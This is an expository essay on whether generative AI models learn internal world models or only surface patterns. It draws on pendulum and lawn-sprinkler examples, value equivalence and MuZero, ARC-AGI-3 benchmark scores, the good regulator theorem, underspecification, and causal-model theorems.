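# Whether generative models understand their domains: practical usefulness and internal world models

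## The question and the terms it needs

A generative model learns from examples of some domain and then produces new examples or continuations, such as text, driving directions, video or weather forecasts. The domain is the part of reality the examples come from, with its own states and rules. A model can be accurate and profitable even if nobody, including its developers, knows whether it has learned how the domain works or only what the examples tend to look like. Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters. Some judge a model by how well it does its job, while others think the structure it has learned determines how far people can trust it on cases unlike its training data.

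### Two predictors of a pendulum

Suppose two people have to predict a pendulum's period T, the time it takes to swing out and back. One has a table of periods she measured, 1.42, 2.01 and 2.46 seconds at lengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, and she draws straight lines between these points to estimate the period at lengths in between. The other uses the formula T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. Between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, their answers never differ by more than about 0.03 seconds, so anyone checking them with a hand-held stopwatch only within that range would struggle to tell them apart.

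For a 4 m pendulum, the formula gives a period of 4.0 seconds, while extending the table's last segment gives about 4.7. The extended line keeps rising by 0.9 seconds per metre, but the real period grows only with the square root of the length. The table's error is larger on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. A 1 m pendulum takes 4.9 seconds there, but the table still gives 2.0. The table has no entry for gravity that could be adjusted, because gravity was the same for every measurement. The formula includes gravity, although its user still has to know that g has changed and put in the new value.

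The formula has limits too. Its derivation replaces the sine of the swing angle with the angle itself, which is nearly exact for small swings but less accurate for wider ones. At 23 degrees to each side, the true period is 1% longer than the formula's value. At 90 degrees it is about 18% longer, so the 1 m pendulum takes nearly 2.4 seconds instead of 2.0, and a table of measured wide swings would be much more accurate than the formula. A fuller equation that keeps the sine works for wide swings, until air drag or a stretching cord makes it inaccurate too. The formula's user can therefore trust it over a wider but still limited range. She also has some warning of where that range ends, because anyone who knows about the small-swing assumption can expect the error at 90 degrees.

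A sceptic can look directly at the pendulum table and formula. But a neural network makes its predictions using numbers set by training, often billions of them, and nobody can tell by looking whether those numbers amount to a table, a formula or some mixture.

### How a generative model learns

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a generative model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. A token is one unit of the sequence, such as a word or piece of a word in text, a move in a game, or a turn like "East" in a set of directions. The paper writes m(a | s) for the probability that the model m assigns to token a after the sequence s.

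Next-token prediction is the usual way to train such a function. The training program feeds in a sequence from the data, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability. To produce new text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nothing in this procedure specifies a map, a game board or a law of physics. If the model develops something like one of these, presumably it improved the model's predictions.

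Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each token's list with the lists for earlier tokens and mixes in information from the ones that score as relevant. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations, and they look for learned structure in them.

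Some generative models, including many that make images and video, use diffusion instead. LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe the method in *Learning Abstractions*. Developers add noise to a training example, and the network learns to remove some of it. Repeating the removal step can turn pure noise into a new picture. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, explains why next-token prediction suits text better than video. The number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible video frame.

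A domain's state is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next, or how likely each outcome is. For a given pendulum, these are its angle and speed. A transition is the step from one state to the next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as s₍t+1₎ ~ p(· | s₍t₎, a₍t₎, e), meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend on the current state, the action taken and the environment. An agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state. A photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not its speed, so two different states can look identical. Training data consist mostly of observations, from which a system has to infer states if it represents them at all.

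A case is in distribution when it is of the same kind as the training data, and out of distribution when it is of a different kind. For the table above, a 1.2 m pendulum on Earth is in distribution and any pendulum on the Moon is out of distribution. The border is often harder to see. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a system that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change that would probably not trouble a human player, the system's performance collapsed. She suspects that it had relied on heuristics, rules that give right answers on familiar cases without following the domain's general rule. She also describes an image classifier for skin lesions that had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. Rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its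 training photographs.

### Three uses of "world model"

The oldest technical use of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In this use, a world model is a learned simulator that replaces the real environment and predicts what follows from a situation and an action. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) credits the idea to Ha and Schmidhuber, who in 2018 proposed training a compact simulator in which an agent could plan. Other accounts trace the phrase to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 idea that minds run small-scale models of reality. Dreamer, a later system, learned its behaviour entirely from its own model's predictions, and MuZero used a learned model to search through possible moves. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), such a simulator has to represent only what is sufficient for useful prediction and control.

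Other researchers use the phrase for something they find inside a network trained only to predict. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to define this use precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is the living room and the model is a floor plan with the robot's position marked. The network contains that model if a simple function of its activations, such as a weighted sum, gives the same floor plan that a person would draw from the room itself. They write this as φ = g∘f₁∘α, where α turns the room into camera data, f₁ is the network's early computation, g is the simple function and φ is the drawing of the plan from the room.

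The function g must be simple because a complicated one might compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues add that the same kind of read-out must not work directly on the raw data, since the network would then have learned nothing that wasn't already easy to read from the data. One example is a 2017 network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found one neuron in it that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed.

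This definition covers only the current state; the effects of actions are deliberately left for later work. A full internal world model requires information inside the system that represents both the domain's states and how they change, and the system must use that information to produce its outputs.

In the remaining use, the phrase describes only a model's outputs, not its internal workings. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered a world when, from every state, it can produce all the continuations the world allows and no others. A model that gives directions in Manhattan would have to be able to generate every legal route, and only routes that follow real streets.

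A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They also note that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called world models do not necessarily contain one under the stricter definition.

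Having a model is also a matter of degree. Mitchell describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, using the solar system as an example. The lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers. A map comes next and shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can be used to work out what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. The pendulum formula ranks well above the look-up table because it can be used to predict the effect of a change in gravity. It is often more useful to ask which questions a system's model could help answer than whether the system has a model.

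Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun both complained about the term "world model" in 2026, but they define it differently. Li, the founder of World Labs, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI" in the company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). She sorts the systems called world models by what they output. Renderers produce pixels, simulators produce states and planners produce actions. LeCun told a podcast that the term is quickly becoming a buzzword, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines a world model more narrowly, as a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state, so that an agent can plan with it. A video generator that accepts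 no actions is therefore a world model in Li's taxonomy, as a renderer, but not under LeCun's definition.

Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li both have a commercial stake in the answer. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop his approach. Li's company, World Labs, sells a simulator, the category she ranks as most consequential. ABC News observes that definitions often follow from what people hope to build. Academic researchers also differ. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task.

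### Two views of competence

On the usefulness view, a system is competent to the extent that it serves its purposes. A clockmaker who builds only pendulums between 0.5 and 1.5 m, on Earth, loses nothing by using the table. If she plans a 4 m pendulum, she should test the table at that length. If it fails there, it is less useful for that job, and nothing further about its internal workings needs explaining. Scientists routinely accept tools like this. LeCun, a critic of language models, tells Manyika that machine learning can produce models that may explain nothing but predict accurately enough and run much faster than a traditional calculation. Supporters of the usefulness view judge a system by its measured performance on the cases people care about.

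On the internal-model view, how far anyone can trust a system in new settings depends on the domain structure it has learned. Supporters of this view worry about untested cases, where two systems with equal scores on familiar cases can behave very differently, as the table and the formula do at 4 m. Vafa and colleagues report that models that planned routes through Manhattan impressively well broke down when detours were introduced. Supporters can accept that the table is useful, and they don't require a complete copy of the domain, since, as Zhu notes, a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. They claim that it matters which properties a model captures, and that good results on familiar cases may not reveal them.

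When tests can cover every case that will ever arise, the two views lead to much the same recommendations. They lead to different ones when conditions change after testing, or when a failure would be too harmful to discover by trial.

### Works, has learned, understands

Much of the argument mixes up three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a system works, which trials answer by measuring results on particular cases. The second is what structure the system has learned. Researchers study this by reading and altering activations, or by checking whether outputs on many related cases are consistent with a single world. The third is whether the system understands. The answer depends partly on what the word means, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about it. Mitchell calls the word ill-defined and cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers.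 They split almost evenly on whether some models trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense.

The pendulum formula shows how the answers can differ. The formula printed on a card works for a 4 m pendulum and expresses how the period depends on length and gravity, but nobody thinks the card understands pendulums.

In *AI for the Real World*, an interview that lists his company in an investor's portfolio, LeCun says that today's models are useful but will not lead to human-level intelligence. In the Brown University lecture, he also questioned what current systems have learned, saying that almost none of those that take actions can predict the results, which may make them dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes nearly the opposite claim in a passage that Mitchell quotes. He says that a network trained to predict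 the next word accurately across many texts is learning a world model. Sales figures and fluent answers are compatible with either position, so deciding between them requires evidence from inside the systems or from how they behave when conditions change.

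## The case for judging a generative system by its usefulness

People who judge a system by its results may be making any of three claims. The first is that competence simply means doing the job well, so the results settle whether a system is competent. The second is that competence may involve more than results, but results are the only part anyone can check. The third is that good results are evidence of a sound internal model. These claims rest on different arguments. For instance, a reliable way of reading a network's activations would refute the second claim but would not affect the first.

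### Turing's replacement question

Readers often attribute the claim about meaning to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

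Yet Turing does not define thinking as success in the imitation game. He accepts that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so play badly. He also says he cannot completely abandon the original question, "Can machines think?", because he expects people to disagree about whether his replacement is fair.

Turing's main argument answers Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replies that, by this standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. He says people avoid this problem through the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. This is a good reply to a demand for proof of feelings, but it is less convincing when the question is what a system has learned about a domain. Nobody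 can check what a chess program feels, but a researcher can look for the positions of the pieces in its activations, alter those activations and see whether its moves change.

Turing also compares his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to discover whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness replies that nobody wants that comparison. Performance is still the only evidence, but the examiner chooses follow-up questions that memorised answers are increasingly unlikely to cover.

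### Theories, robots and statistics

The economist Milton Friedman came closer to treating usefulness as the only standard, although he was writing about scientific theories. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argues that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. Critics had complained that economic theory describes businesspeople making calculations they never make. Friedman answers that a theory's assumptions need only be good enough "for the purpose in hand", and that the accuracy of its predictions shows whether they are.

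One of Friedman's examples is the formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance s that a body falls in a vacuum in time t, with g at about 32 feet per second per second. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and Friedman thinks it is foolish to ask whether that is close enough to zero without saying what is falling. A compact ball dropped from a 64-foot roof lands after very nearly the 2 seconds the formula gives, but a feather takes far longer. The formula also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air there is thinner. It implies a speed of 800 feet per second after the first 10,000 feet, and air drag keeps an ordinary ball well below that.

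Friedman treats a statement of where the formula works as part of the hypothesis. By that standard, a company that says its route planner works, without saying in which cities or with how many roads closed, has made an incomplete claim.

Friedman does not think that success reveals the process behind it. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths, and one can use those formulas to predict his shots without believing that he does the calculations. Friedman still prefers some accurate theories to others. The leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight, and also as one would expect if sunlight simply helped leaves to grow. He prefers the growth explanation because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests on many other phenomena. The same reasoning favours the pendulum formula over the table, without any appeal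 to what either represents.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* that competent behaviour may not need a central model of the world. His robots connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and kept sensing the room instead of using a stored map. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks on the traditional expectation that a machine needs "an objective model of the world with individuated entities". She also quotes his remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation at all, which he denied, allowing for partial models.

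If Brooks is right, competence can be poor evidence of an internal model, because a robot may succeed just by looking at its surroundings again. A system that has to predict the result of an action before anyone takes it can't observe that result, so it needs some other source for its answer.

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, thought his profession focused too much on supposed mechanisms. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% assumed a particular mechanism behind their data, such as a linear equation with random noise, and estimated its parameters. The other 2% treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted new data well.

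Breiman worked on a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to detect chlorine in compounds without paying a chemist to examine each mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which a compound breaks. His team had 30,000 compounds of known structure. They used 25,000 to build a decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. The same kind of test showed that his attempt to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead had failed. That model used more than 450 weather variables and seven years of data, but it raised too many false alarms.

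Breiman argues that the larger culture's checks are weak. When he simulated seven-dimensional data with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Two statisticians can therefore fit different models to the same data, pass all the usual checks and reach different conclusions about how nature works. He concludes that predictive accuracy is a better guide, and that accurate algorithms can also yield more reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs. Forecasting centres that run learned weather models rely on a similar argument. But judging models by accuracy doesn't solve the problem of rival models, since two algorithms can be equally accurate on the test set and differ elsewhere, as the pendulum table and formula do.

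Peter Norvig, a computer scientist then at Google, is the clearest defender of the claim that results are evidence of a sound model. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he responds to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had criticised statistical models of language at an MIT symposium in 2011. Norvig quotes Chomsky's complaint that the field had invented a new notion of success: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." Course slides from the MIT Media Lab (2015) list the objections Norvig attributes to Chomsky, including that a statistical model may simulate a phenomenon accurately but in completely the wrong way.

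Norvig agrees that engineering success is neither the goal nor the measure of science. But he thinks a system that works must be getting something right, so its success is "evidence (but not proof)" that the model behind it is good science. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the success. A chlorine detector that works on 5,000 new compounds has probably picked up something real about chlorine, but it may have picked up something that holds only for the kinds of compounds in the agency's collection.

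### Judging a simulator by the agent it helps

Yang (2026) applies the usefulness view to learned simulators in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman game players because a computer can play millions of games quickly. Practice in the real world is often slower or riskier. A robot has to move in real time, one step in machine-learning engineering can mean days of training a model, and a scientific result can take months to validate. A program that practises on someone's live computer account could transfer their money by mistake. Yang therefore proposes that agents do most of their practice and testing inside a learned simulator and use the real world sparingly, to collect data and validate results.

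Her simulator has three parts, which predict what follows an action, how much reward the action brings and what tasks the agent is likely to face. Running a policy π in the simulator gives an estimate ρ̂(π) of the total reward ρ(π) the policy would earn in reality. For someone choosing between two policies, the simulator is useful if the policy with the higher estimate also does better in the real world. Roboticists already use learned simulators to compare policies this way.

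*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a paper from research groups in Shanghai, Zhejiang and Singapore, states the view more explicitly. It judges a world model by how much it improves the agent that uses it, whereas other researchers had graded world models by what the models could do, from predicting one step to simulating many. The paper uses the term "world proxy" for anything that gives an agent feedback it would otherwise have to get from the real environment. This includes predictions of the next state, records of past failures, and programs that check whether a plan is safe. Much of this would not count as a world model on the stricter definitions, since a record of past failures need not represent how anything works.

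Accuracy still matters under this proposal. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* requires a proxy to draw on evidence from the real environment and warns that a confidently wrong proxy can be worse than none. A bad prediction that an agent consults once may spoil one decision, but errors in a simulator used to train the agent can affect everything it does afterwards. A higher score inside the simulator doesn't show that the agent has improved, because it may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Showing improvement requires measuring the agent's performance on particular tasks in the real environment. Both papers are proposals, and the evidence for them has to come from applications.

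### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the idea of a good-enough simulator. A policy π gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each state. The policy's value function vπ(s) is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π, with a discount factor γ below 1 making later rewards count for less. A model of the environment is a pair (r, p), where r gives the expected reward for each action in each state and p gives the probabilities of the next state.

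A planning program can find vπ by repeated correction. It starts with any guess v about what each state is worth and applies the Bellman operator:

𝒯π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is an action chosen by π, S′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over both. The new value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Each application is a Bellman update, and repeated updates make any starting guess converge to vπ.

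The program normally has to compute these updates with a learned model instead of the true r and p. Grimm and colleagues call the model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if it gives the same Bellman updates as the environment for every policy in Π and every function in V. Such a model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those updates. If Π contains every policy and planning never produces a value function outside V, the planner reaches the same solution with the model as with the real environment.

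Suppose an action leads to room X 90% of the time and to room Y 10% of the time, and a model has these probabilities reversed. If the action itself brings no reward, future rewards aren't discounted, and both rooms are worth 10, the action's true expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, and the model's estimate is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Planning with the model therefore works as well as planning with the true probabilities, even though the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

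Now the goal changes so that room X is worth 0, while the layout of the rooms and the effects of the action stay the same. The model gives the action a value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the true value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. If another action offers a certain 5, a planner that relies on the model will choose the first action instead, though it is worth only 1.

Grimm and colleagues prove that a model which is right for some set of functions is also right for all their weighted sums, so some changes of aim are safe. If both rooms become worth 20, the model still gives the right answer, because the new value function is a multiple of the old one. Values of 0 and 10 are not a multiple of 10 and 10, so the theorem did not guarantee a correct answer in that case. That case is also much more informative, because any probability of reaching X gives the correct total when both rooms are worth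 10, but only the true 90% does when X is worth 0.

As the policies and value functions become more varied, fewer models pass. With 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a full table of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. If a model must give the right updates for four independent policies and five independent value functions, at most 200 of those numbers remain free. With ten independent value functions, none remain free and only the true model passes. In this setting, a model useful enough for every purpose must therefore be accurate about everything. The result concerns a model's predictions, so it doesn't show how a network would store them. Other theorems link an agent's competence across many goals to what it must have learned about its environment.

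Most real systems have a few purposes and limited capacity, and for such systems the theory favours ignoring some of the world. Models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. Next-token prediction works the same way. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such methods ignore what the model is for and may use capacity on irrelevant details. Grimm and colleagues prove that a limited model trained by maximum likelihood can get the relevant updates wrong even when another model of the same size would get them exactly right.

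They also tried this on small standard problems, including moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data by acting at random, trained one model with each method, used each model to plan a policy and measured how well that policy did in the real environment. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when model capacity was most restricted. But they tested each model only on the task it was built for, so the experiments show the benefit of specialising without showing how much worse a specialised model does when the task changes.

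MuZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system that fits this pattern. It turns the current position into a list of numbers, calculates how that list would change after each of several possible moves, and predicts rewards, the eventual outcome and promising next moves. Training corrects those predictions but never requires the numbers to reproduce the board or the screen, so MuZero can discard whatever does not help it choose a move.

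MuZero came first, and Grimm and colleagues offer value equivalence as an explanation of why it works. They call this a conjecture and say it leaves out many important details. In their comparison of five such systems, only MuZero trains on both many policies and many functions, which they think may explain its stronger performance. If so, it did well partly because its training was broad enough to rule out many wrong models. Its success shows that a system can plan extremely well without being trained to represent the state of the game. Its results don't show whether it ends up representing the state anyway.

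### Testing on unfamiliar games

The two rooms illustrate the main objection to the usefulness view. People always measure usefulness on particular cases and for particular aims, and a perfect record on those is weak evidence of how a system will do on others. Supporters of the view can reply that they can test a system in new situations too, by changing its aims or surroundings and seeing whether it fails, much as Turing's examiner does.

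*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) attempts this on a large scale with a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, and the score measures efficiency against the number of actions people need. A system has to learn each game's rules while playing, so it cannot do well by recalling the rules of a familiar game.

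Scores rose very quickly in 2026. By the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures, the best model at the March release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on July 24. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on September 3, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that passes each screen of the game to the model and sends back the model's chosen action. The harness also affects how much of the earlier play the model can still consult, which matters a great deal in a long game whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so this is the score to compare with theirs. The 99.9% comes from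 the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software can reasonably care more about the 99.9%. It is harder to infer anything about the model from either number. If the software preserves useful notes about a game, some of the system's information about the rules may be in those notes rather than in the network's activations. A researcher who examined only the network could miss that information, and anyone who credited the network with the whole score would overestimate what it can do alone.

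Even so, the reply has force. ARC-AGI-3 scores revealed a severe weakness in March without anyone looking inside a model, and later scores showed that newer systems had largely overcome it. Because players must work out unfamiliar rules, high scores on these games are better evidence that a system can model new environments than success at a familiar game would be.

However, the games are new in ways that their designers chose. Developers can also study the public examples and train on similar games, so their systems may get better at the test without getting better at handling other kinds of change. The foundation can run as many games as it likes because losing one does no harm, but nobody can test a robot or a medical system that freely in the situations where its failures would do the most harm.

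## Why an internal model should matter in new settings

Philosophers and engineers have long argued informally that a system needs an internal model to cope with new situations. Since 2024, researchers have proved theorems that make part of this argument precise.

### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could use it to try out several actions, pick the best and prepare for a danger before meeting it. One of his examples of a model was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds oscillations of different frequencies. It looks nothing like the sea, but its output rises and falls as the tide does at a particular port. Craik also expected every model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

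Suppose a driver has to decide whether an old bridge will hold a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it. Past crossings don't settle the question, but the driver can use a model of how the beams carry weight to predict whether the bridge will hold. Craik gave a plausible account of why such models would help, but he did not show that a successful system must have one.

### The good regulator theorem

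Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked on the theory of control, seemed to supply the missing proof in 1970. Their paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, became a slogan in control theory and cognitive science.

In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome predictable. They measure predictability by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. A heater that keeps a greenhouse at exactly 20 degrees on cold, mild and warm days is a perfect regulator by this measure.

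The proof first shows that an optimal regulator uses several responses to one state only if they all lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, always choosing the response with the more common outcome would lower the entropy. For instance, one heater on high and two on low might both bring the greenhouse to 20 degrees on a cold day. Conant and Ashby call alternating between such responses unnecessarily complex, so they keep only one. The simplest optimal regulator then has exactly one response for each state, and they count this mapping from states to responses as a model.

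This proves much less than the title states. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) that it shows that some good regulators are models in this sense, not that all are. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adds that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which a robot with ordinary sensors doesn't have.

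The mapping can also be trivial, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its heater is off. The best regulator leaves the heater off every day. This policy assigns one response to each kind of weather, so it counts as a model of the weather even though it contains no information about it. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so a greenhouse that is always at 50 degrees would count as perfectly regulated.

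Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, including those with limited senses and a memory. An outside observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from what it senses. But the beliefs can be trivial, as in the cellar, and the interpretation depends on choices the observer makes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a good regulator to work in other settings.

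### Equal scores from different mechanisms

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued against inferring how a system works from how well it performs. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. At each turn, their machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next line. The machine would do well in Turing's imitation game, but Block thinks the only intelligence it shows is the programmers'. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

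No one could build this machine, because if an interrogator had 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 30 turns, the list would need at least 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block needed it only to be possible in principle, since his claim was about what intelligence means. But a real generative model with billions of parameters cannot store a list like that, so if it converses well, it must be using something more compact. That could be a general rule or a large collection of heuristics that happen to cover the usual cases.

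Training does not always determine which of these a network learns. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained copies of the same network on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers that training starts from. Fifty image classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. The accuracy of classifiers for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

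D'Amour and colleagues also use a standard epidemic model to explain this. Infected people pass on a disease at a rate of β per day and recover at a rate of γ per day. At first almost everyone can still catch it, so the number infected grows in proportion to e^((β−γ)t), and early case counts determine only the difference β − γ. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 produce the same early curve as rates of 0.6 and 0.4, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and only about 6% with the second.

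Both versions of the epidemic model have the right equations, so a system can have the right general structure and still be badly wrong in new conditions if its data don't determine the details. The learner then fills in those details according to its inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in some ways rather than others. The image experiments show that ordinary test scores don't identify the copies that will cope with a change. Because the experiments measured only outputs, they don't show that the better copies had better internal models, since a favourable inductive bias might have been enough to make them cope better.

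### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) examine whether a favourable bias can replace a model. They ask what a system must have learned if it makes good decisions under a very wide range of changes to its environment. They conclude that it must have learned a causal model, which specifies which variables directly affect which others and how probable each variable's values are given the values of its direct causes.

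A causal model represents causes as well as correlations. If records show that a lawn is usually wet when its sprinkler is on, the sprinkler may be wetting the lawn, or the wet lawn may be triggering the sprinkler. These two explanations predict different results if somebody forces the sprinkler on, an intervention researchers write as do(sprinkler = on).

In the theorem, an agent observes some of the variables in its environment and makes a decision. It then receives a utility, or score, that depends on the decision and the variables. Its regret δ is the best achievable average utility minus its own. The environment can change through local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or swapping on and off. It can also change through mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability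 q and another otherwise.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. Classification and forecasting usually qualify, but most robotics doesn't.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment, since an agent with such a policy would have nothing to learn.
- The list of variables includes every common cause of the others, though the agent need not observe them all.
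- Whoever examines the agent knows its utility function.

The agent is also told which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to detect the change itself would need at least the same knowledge.

Under these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks, the optimal policies under all these changes determine the complete causal model of every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions are exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely another varies but never changes the average utility. The theorem doesn't cover variables with no influence on the utility, so it doesn't require a system to reproduce every detail of its surroundings, which LeCun also considers unnecessary.

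The lawn example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent guesses whether the lawn is wet and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An experimenter tells it that someone will force the sprinkler on with probability q and will otherwise force the lawn to be dry. Let p be the unknown probability that the lawn is wet when the sprinkler is forced on. A guess of "wet" is right with probability qp, and a guess of "dry" is right with probability 1 − qp. As q rises, an optimal agent therefore switches from "dry" to "wet" when qp reaches one half. If the experimenter raises q gradually and the agent switches at q = 0.625, the experimenter can calculate that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

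She can repeat this with the sprinkler forced off and the lawn sometimes forced wet. If that gives a probability of 0.3, the sprinkler must affect the lawn, because 0.8 and 0.3 differ. The theory doesn't allow causal loops, so the lawn can't also affect the sprinkler. Finally, she leaves the sprinkler alone and finds from the agent's guesses that the lawn is wet 40% of the time. The sprinkler must then be on 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, and so on.

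Real agents aren't optimal, so a second theorem covers agents with some regret. If an agent's regret is at most δ under every change, its policy determines an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out a policy with low regret under any of these changes.

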